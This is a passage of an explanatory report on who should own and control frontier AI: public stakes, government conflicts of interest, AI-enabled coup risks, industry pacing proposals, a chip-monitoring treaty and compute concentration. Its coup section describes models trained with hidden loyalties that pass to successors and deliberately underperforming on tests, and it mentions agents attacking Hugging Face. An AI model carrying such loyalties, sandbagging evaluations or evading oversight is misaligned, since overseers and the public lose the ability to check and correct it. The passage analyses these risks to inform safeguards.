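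A holder of exactly half the votes can block an ordinary shareholder resolution but can't pass one alone. Shareholders also rarely vote on model releases. They elect directors, who choose the managers who make those decisions. The commission's power over a release would therefore depend on the board. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reports that Sanders's plan, as first announced, included equal representation on each company's board. With a tied vote, the public directors could stop a release that needed the board's approval, but not one that managers could make unless the board objected, and the company would hold the weights under either rule.

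Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5% of its value each year. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The bill would also let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing.

Opponents object to how the government would get its shares. American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, notes that the bill would override company bylaws, which normally require the board or shareholders to approve new shares. Supporters think the courts would allow a tax paid in shares. LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars on the left, cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Unlike the shells, shares would give the government votes in the companies it taxes.

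BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and a filibuster or a veto could stop any new version. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that Sanders demanded immediate action on AI from Congress in a recent Senate speech.

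### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI has proposed a much smaller public stake. Its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, called for a public wealth fund. According to The Free Press Journal, the fund could invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that Altman wanted all the leading American developers to give the same share to a national fund. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. The article adds that Congress would probably have to approve the plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given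 no sign that they would join.

Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so the stake would have been worth:

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

That is about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5%, as Sanders's would, each person would receive about $6 a year. By November OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion and the annual payment would be about $9 per person. If OpenAI paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments.

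A sovereign fund would be larger, and could pay out more, if more companies took part. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a 5% stake in six large companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be worth about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person roughly $118.

A 5% stake would give the government very little control over OpenAI. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, which nobody has settled, they would decide a resolution only when the other shareholders split almost evenly. The Japanese investor SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13%, Arab48 reports, but it does not run the company. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the directors. The government would get a share of any profits, while OpenAI's managers would still decide on releases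 and keep the weights.

| Proposal | Who votes the shares | Who appoints managers | Who decides on releases | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Unspecified; private owners could keep their votes | The government, perhaps with Senate confirmation of key officials | The government at first; companies later, for civilian products | The joint venture, under state protection |
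| Sanders's bill | The commission votes half, other owners the rest | Boards that the commission helps to elect | Managers, unless the board stops them | The companies |
| Altman's 5% | Unsettled | The existing boards | Managers | The companies |

President Trump has welcomed the idea of a public stake but has not committed to one. In June he confirmed the talks with OpenAI and said the arrangement would make the public a partner in AI's growth, Asianet Newsable reports. In October, according to Sen, he said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one that gave the government a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In November he told the New York Post that he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. Senior officials say people should take the Nvidia idea seriously, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). But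 Trump had not raised it with the company by 1 December, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that Nvidia does not need government aid.

The administration has quickly bought stakes in other industries. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since January 2025 for shares or rights to acquire them, at a cost of around $30 billion. The deals cover chips, minerals, energy and quantum computing, but none of the companies the article names is a frontier AI developer. By early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal.

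### Owner, customer and regulator

If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever its actions lowered the company's value. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. According to Tom's Hardware, Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before the company offered the government a stake.

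The government's financial interest grows with its stake. Suppose a safety order cut the value of AI companies by a tenth. A government with 5% of OpenAI, at the March valuation, would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small beside the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. The commission would have enough votes to demand caution, but millions of voters would notice the smaller payments. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that such a state would have reasons to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could pay for one out of taxes.

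The government is also a customer. Asianet Newsable reports that during the June talks, the White House directed national security agencies to speed up their use of commercial AI models. An agency that relies on a model has its own reason to oppose an order to take that model offline, even if the state owns no shares in the developer.

Nvidia shows how far these conflicts can go even when the government owns no stake. In November its board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later. The White House said Trump was "totally involved", while Huang reportedly denied that Trump had pressured the board. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) quotes Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, as saying Nvidia had become "too big to fail". The government also takes a cut of some of the sales it is supposed to restrict. Mint's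 *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) explains that, under a January 2026 rule, some licences to sell AI chips to China require an estimated 15 to 20% of the proceeds to go to the Treasury.

The government already has interests of its own, so it would not be a disinterested regulator even if it refused public stakes. Taking a stake would still add to those interests, and a large one would add a great deal.

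### A fund with limited votes

One possible remedy is to put the shares in an independent trust. The president could not dismiss its trustees at will, and a fixed formula would set the annual payout. The trust would have no votes, or would vote only on a short list of matters such as a sale of the company. The officials who test models and license exports would have no role in the trust.

Hill and Menke propose something close to the first part, a permanent federal fund run by a trust, mainly because they fear the government would spend all of Altman's fund. Current practice is very different. Mint quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, saying that Washington's growing portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

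A ring-fence would make it harder for a president to use the shares to reward a friendly executive or punish a hostile one. It would do less to reduce the interest in high share prices, because the payments would still depend on them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund avoids much of this problem by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American AI fund couldn't do that, since the companies it is meant to share in are American.

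Limiting the votes also gives up what Sanders wants most, a public say in what the companies do. A government that cared more about control than income could ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions and need not carry any claim on profits. The Trump administration already has one in US Steel. In an AI company, a golden share could let the government block a model release or a transfer of weights abroad without having a financial interest in the company's growth. The officials who used the veto would still answer to a president with his own political interests.

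## The case for limits on every holder

Some researchers would not trust a president or a chief executive with these assets unless other people could stop them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue this in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

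### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

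In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that plotters in a conventional coup succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already joined. They capture a radio station, announce their victory and hope nobody contradicts them. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with the apparent winner, and a tenth of an army can prevail if the rest do nothing. But the new rulers still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

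AI could remove both obstacles. A plotter with obedient robots doesn't have to persuade soldiers, and a general strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Once in power, the ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

### Loyalty, concealment and access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, and the most straightforward is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the person in charge. Whoever decides how to train a model also decides whose orders it follows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a foreign threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. In another, managers at an AI company train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. It would then help an executive tamper with the company's next model if no law forbade it.

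A president could get loyal machines through an ordinary purchasing contract, without owning any chips or weights. Davidson told AXRP that American law might already allow military robots to follow the commander-in-chief without checks, although he thinks this would go against the Constitution's intent.

The second risk factor is a hidden loyalty, which means a model has been trained to secretly serve one person or group. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to train the next model to serve him secretly, and that model trains its successors to do the same. Eventually the armed forces use one of these models to design their drones. Every copy of the weights carries the same loyalty, so one compromised training run can affect millions of AI workers.

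In April 2025, Forethought judged this very hard to do unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work and the deceptions researchers had trained into models were easy to discover. Automated AI research would remove the need for human accomplices. Detection methods should improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect and no access to its training data.

The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which depends on compute as well as weights. Forethought's very rough estimate is that by 2030 a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system that thinks as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This illustrates Amodei's point that identical weights give more power to whoever has more chips.

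Access could narrow even if several companies survive. A developer could withhold a dangerous model from the public and most of its own staff, while its chief executive demands an unrestricted version and assigns more chips to his own projects. A head of state could also demand an unrestricted version on national security grounds. If the model has a hidden loyalty to someone, that person could tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

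With those advantages, a plotter might hack the army's robots or secretly build new ones. A head of state might not need force, and could use the AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents until no effective checks remained. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would take two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16% if the second figure assumes the first step has happened. He then wondered whether to raise his estimate, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup.

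### Remedies for companies and governments

Forethought wants developers to start with written rules for how their models behave. Those rules would require a model to obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors should then check models for hidden loyalties. They would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code.

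Developers should make tampering harder by having different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Several people should review the code, and senior executives should face the same security checks as everyone else. Developers should also compute a digital fingerprint from the whole weights file immediately after training. This short code changes if anyone alters the weights, so it can expose later tampering, but it can't reveal a loyalty that someone trained in earlier.

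Forethought also wants developers to share access to powerful AI, though it doesn't ask them to publish everything. It proposes that several government bodies oversee models that can design weapons. People defending critical computer systems would get hacking tools before anyone else, and employees and auditors would have the best models for AI research. Models that are good at political strategy would usually go to the public. Developers could provide much of this access by hosting the models and keeping the weights private, so Forethought's plan is compatible with Amodei's objection to publishing dangerous weights.

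Governments should require these measures through laws and purchasing contracts. They should buy military AI from several independent developers and divide command so that nobody controls enough machines to stage a coup. Forethought suggests off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on citizens within the country. Legislators from all major parties should know what the leading developers' models can do, including unreleased ones.

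Davidson told AXRP that two developers would provide much of the protection that comes from competition. They could inspect each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let OpenAI's system steer a robot while Anthropic's system had the power to shut it down. These safeguards work only if both developers stay near the frontier, since a much weaker model might miss what the stronger one was doing. Davidson also thinks a very carefully designed government project could be safer than the present arrangement because there are so few checks now, though he would still prefer several regulated companies.

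### Would anyone notice?

Davidson argues that opponents of a coup may be unable to stop it even if they have powerful AI too. Their AI can give them advice, but they can't install it on robots that the government controls or give it the legal powers of a government office. If the plotters have exclusive access to the best AI, their opponents' AI will also be much worse.

Employees are a better safeguard for now. Davidson agrees that a company couldn't ask its staff to keep a coup secret, because someone would talk. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work and fewer people need to know about a plot. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. People lead the rest, so a plot at Anthropic would probably still need human accomplices.

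A company would also have to worry about being caught years later. Davidson imagines a new test, run on stored weights, revealing a loyalty that a developer had inserted five years earlier. Armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and he concedes that one company may be unable to control them all. A president who openly demands loyal robots faces neither problem, but would first have to get the best models from the companies that already have them.

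The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, argued that an executive who can train a model to hide its loyalties should worry that it is also hiding goals of its own. Davidson thinks the company might rule this out with tests it had never trained the model to pass. But he accepts that a plotter would have to get AI into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would want to, and that fear of the AI might deter some people.

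### When fear of a coup becomes a reason for one

A leader who believes that a rival could use AI to seize power has a reason to seize it first. Even the remedies can be misused, since a president could appoint loyal "overseers" to an AI company in the name of preventing a coup. A government might also race harder against China to keep the wrong people from developing powerful AI first.

Forethought replies that nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people should want rules that apply to everyone. This is a good argument to make to a politician or executive who expects to lose a contest for power. It's less persuasive to someone already ahead, because a president or the head of the leading developer may have a fairly good idea of the odds.

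The same people could remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought admits this but thinks many would-be plotters are opportunists who would never go looking for a chance. Some safeguards would also be hard for one person to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would object if they lost access to information. Safeguards that impose little burden might last longer, because a leader couldn't easily blame them for slowing the work.

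Filan also objected that an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might make a country too stable. The United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson found this hard to answer. He said anyone who automates an army decides in advance, deliberately or not, which side it will take in a constitutional crisis. He considered training the machines to predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith, but Filan pointed out that good faith is hard to define.

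### Slowing down until the checks exist

Forethought says the safeguards it proposes must be in place before AI can give much help with a coup. Few of them are law, so one response is to delay that kind of AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

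According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories agree that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet. They disagree about much else, and they did not call for a pause. Amodei signed, and by early August the list had grown to 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

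Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry, and that the attack on Hugging Face in July had alarmed him. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of similarly misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes his three steps:

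- Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company computers and about as much access as its own risk staff have. They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions.
- AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The US government would have to exempt them from competition law so that they could negotiate.
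- Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. It might include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, and Infobae points out that this step lets outsiders check what the company does without slowing it down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Davidson and his colleagues are right, withholding capabilities could make matters worse, because the public would fall further behind the people inside the companies.

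#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since chosen METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an embedded evaluator. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. They can publish what they learn about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can ask them to redact only information in categories defined in advance. User data, legal material and details of the models' architecture are off limits. OpenAI has also said it will let outsiders evaluate its models.

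In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that neither company has quite kept its promise, since both are holding back access to protect their intellectual property. The arrangement is still a real gain in transparency, and it resembles what Forethought asked for. It lets METR inspect and publish, but the reported terms don't let METR stop a training run or keep an executive away from an unrestricted model.

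In a separate project that began earlier in the year, METR studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI. On 5 November it reported that the pace had about doubled in a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

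Critics say Anthropic calls for restraint while signing deals for $500 billion of compute, as thezvi recounts. They also object that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override many state laws and make it hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei answers by listing costly decisions, such as delaying the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. In a follow-up to his September essay, he says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He wants it to require audited risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first.

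### International monitoring of chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want governments to stop the race altogether because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and his MIRI colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

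The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10<sup>22</sup>. The draft also covers chips that people already own. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Owners could still use the chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

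An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them working flat out would need about two years to reach the ban:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

Their combined memory is 1,280 gigabytes, so an unmonitored owner could still run a published trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The draft therefore does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

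Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. If they make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a permitted run would achieve ten times as much after a little over two years. The MIRI researchers therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, though research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

Monitoring would limit both companies and governments, as long as the governments kept cooperating. But the treaty would also put most of a country's powerful chips in places that its government knew about, so a president who expelled the inspectors could easily find the chips. Forethought's safeguards inside each country would still matter, and so would the other countries' willingness to respond.

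### The facts on which the views divide

People who favour private owners, public control or limits on everyone have different values, but they also make different predictions. Much of their disagreement comes down to these questions:

- How few companies hold the compute and the best models, and how long do their leads last? Customers can switch suppliers and developers can inspect one another only if there are several good ones.
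- Can a company keep valuable training data from its rivals? If it can, small developers may fail to catch up even when chips get cheaper.
- What could an executive, an employee or an AI agent do to a model without colleagues noticing? Aschenbrenner worries mostly about foreign spies, while Davidson and his colleagues worry more about the people in charge.
- Which transfers can anyone undo? A government can sell its shares, but a developer can't recall published weights.
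- What can governments already order companies to do? If a president can take over compute under existing law, private ownership protects people less than its supporters hope.
- Do companies and governments acquire more because they expect rules later? If they do, waiting for better legislation favours whoever is buying now.

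## How concentrated compute and models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and all except Meta rent out computing power. Governments used to own a much larger share. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) puts the private sector's share of AI computing capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025, though its records cover only 10 to 20% of the total.

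Companies rarely say how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers start with Nvidia's revenue, roughly half of which comes from its largest cloud customers. They use financial analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, then check the results against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. They convert every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

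Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first among AI chip owners, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total. Google's own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of these, though the plausible range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

### An index of concentration

Competition authorities often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the holders' percentage shares:

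HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

If one company holds everything, the index is 100², or 10,000. Four equal holders give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a hundred equal holders give 100. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so a company with 25% adds 625 points, while five companies with 5% each add 125 together. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, a market was highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800.

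Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four large owners. The table also includes xAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, and is based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
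| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 | 78% | 1,265 |

Smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others own the remaining 22%. If none of them owns more than CoreWeave, they add at most about 90 points to the index. That puts it between 1,265 and 1,355, well below both American thresholds.

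This would hold even if the estimates were off by a fair amount. Given the uncertainty about Google's TPUs, the index of 1,265 could be anywhere between about 1,170 and 1,340. In a newsletter about the same data, Epoch AI put the five companies' combined share at about two-thirds, which would lower the index to roughly 1,100.

### Owners, users, suppliers and countries

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures because they rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million, possibly higher than OpenAI's, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and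 products such as search.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million. Some of the 20 million had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that 16 million were running, assuming installation took three months. The five would then have used 38% of the world's working compute. If installation took six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five would have used just over half.

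The index for users depends on which compute is counted. The five developers contribute only about 325 points if their shares are taken from all working compute, but about 2,220 if they are taken from just the compute the five use between them. The lower figure is more relevant to a start-up looking for chips to rent, because the start-up also competes with advertising systems, smaller developers and many other users. The higher figure is more relevant to estimating how many companies could train the next frontier model.

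It is also sometimes unclear who the user is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and counting those servers would add about a quarter to OpenAI's compute. But OpenAI does not operate them and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, has had no share of their revenue since April 2026.

The supply of chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and that share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,600. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

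Epoch AI estimates from the same partial records of clusters that about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States in May 2025 and 15% was in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of compute at the end of that year, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The top of that range would raise the Chinese share to about 13%, so Chinese companies together would own about as much compute as Amazon.

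Trade records support the suspicion of large-scale smuggling. Over those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| What one counts | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips, by manufacturer | TSMC, almost all | Close to 10,000 |
| Clusters, by country, May 2025 | United States, about 75% | About 5,900 |
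| Compute, by chip designer | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Compute of the five developers, by user, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | About 2,220 |
| All compute, by owner, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 1,265 to 1,355 |
| All working compute, by user, December 2025 | OpenAI, about 11% | At least 325 |

The claims that a handful of companies control AI compute and that the market is fairly open may both be based on good numbers. Each row also corresponds to a different power. Nvidia and TSMC can refuse to supply new chips, but they can't easily stop a customer from using the ones it already has. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to chips that are already running.

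### One data centre in Memphis

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia supplied the site's chips, and SpaceX owns them through its merger with xAI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The site is subject to American and Tennessee law whoever rents it.

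The same chips therefore count toward Nvidia's share by supplier, SpaceX's by owner, Anthropic's by user and America's by country. Colossus 2 is even harder to attribute because outside investors own part of it. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI.

The lease transferred control of many chips but not their ownership. Before it, xAI owned the chips and decided what to run on them. Anthropic now decides, though SpaceX, a competitor, can cut off its access if the contract allows. The index for owners is unchanged. With the other figures held at their December levels, moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic would raise the index among the five developers from about 2,220 to 2,360.

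Under the 2023 guidelines, American authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in a highly concentrated market. The lease adds about 140. It isn't a merger, and a lawyer would probably not accept "compute used by five developers" as a market, but it shows how much an ordinary rental contract can change concentration.

### Spending and fundraising

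Most of the chips in use at the end of 2026 will be too new to be included in the ownership estimates above. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI finds that sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth rate held in 2026, buyers would add another 33 million, or more than 60% of the stock at the end of the year.

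Capital spending by the large cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November, compared with $11 billion in 2024. Amazon spent the most, but a good part of that went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the five companies' spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

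A company in that position has to draw on savings, borrow or find partners, and lenders and partners gain a claim on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data centre, and some technology companies use their clusters as collateral for loans. A lender may be able to take the chips or force a sale if the borrower can't pay, but it doesn't decide what runs on the cluster.

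Google's lead in compute could grow or shrink. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used to assign every TPU to Google. But Anthropic, a Google competitor, planned to buy a large number in 2026, so it may own some of these chips.

#### The developers' share

OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because the chips also improved. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

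Much of OpenAI's money comes from its suppliers. In February Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, Nairametrics reports. The round reached $122 billion in March. OpenAI has found November's round much harder, cutting its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. The $11 billion that arrived on 6 November would pay for about eleven weeks of compute at the planned rate. Investors get a share of any profits but little control over the company, as the government would with the 5% stake that Altman proposed.

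Anthropic has financed more of its growth from sales. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. In China, DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics.

Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Then:

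share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>*t*</sup>

The two companies would use 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and the trend couldn't continue much beyond five years because their share can't exceed 100%. Their growth would have to slow to the industry's pace, or the industry would have to build faster. Smaller customers may already be paying more because of their growth. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause.

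### Mergers and looser deals

SpaceX's merger with xAI gave a rocket company ownership of a frontier developer's chips. Elon Musk ran both companies, so the merger changed the chips' legal owner more than it changed who was in charge of them. It didn't change the index, because SpaceX didn't own another large stock of AI chips. If the index grouped chips by the person in charge, Musk would have about 3.4% of the world's total, combining xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents with the 120,000 that Tesla, which he also runs, reported in September 2025. The merger should also give the Saudi company Humain shares in SpaceX in exchange for its $3 billion investment in xAI.

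Other acquisitions involve software and customers, which a count of chips doesn't measure. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let the largest designer of AI chips remove models from Hugging Face's platform or make some easier to find than others. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, an AI programming tool, is about access to programmers and potentially to records of how they work, which could be valuable training data if Cursor's terms let its owner use them.

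Some companies avoid a full merger by hiring a rival's staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company, but Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger and cleared it that September. The deal didn't require a transfer of chips, and Inflection kept its model weights, but it lost most of the people who knew how to build the next model.

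Competition authorities can therefore review a deal whatever its legal form. They are less likely to review a lease like the one for Colossus 1, where the landlord and tenant remain rivals and nobody buys a company.

### How far behind everyone else is

Published weights would spread control if they were nearly as good as the best closed models. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. That lag is short for a hospital or bank that wants to run its own model, but it may be long in a contest between attackers and defenders. The gap could differ in other fields.

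The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test. If a developer keeps a better model inside the company for three months, open-weight models are nine or ten months behind what its staff can use.

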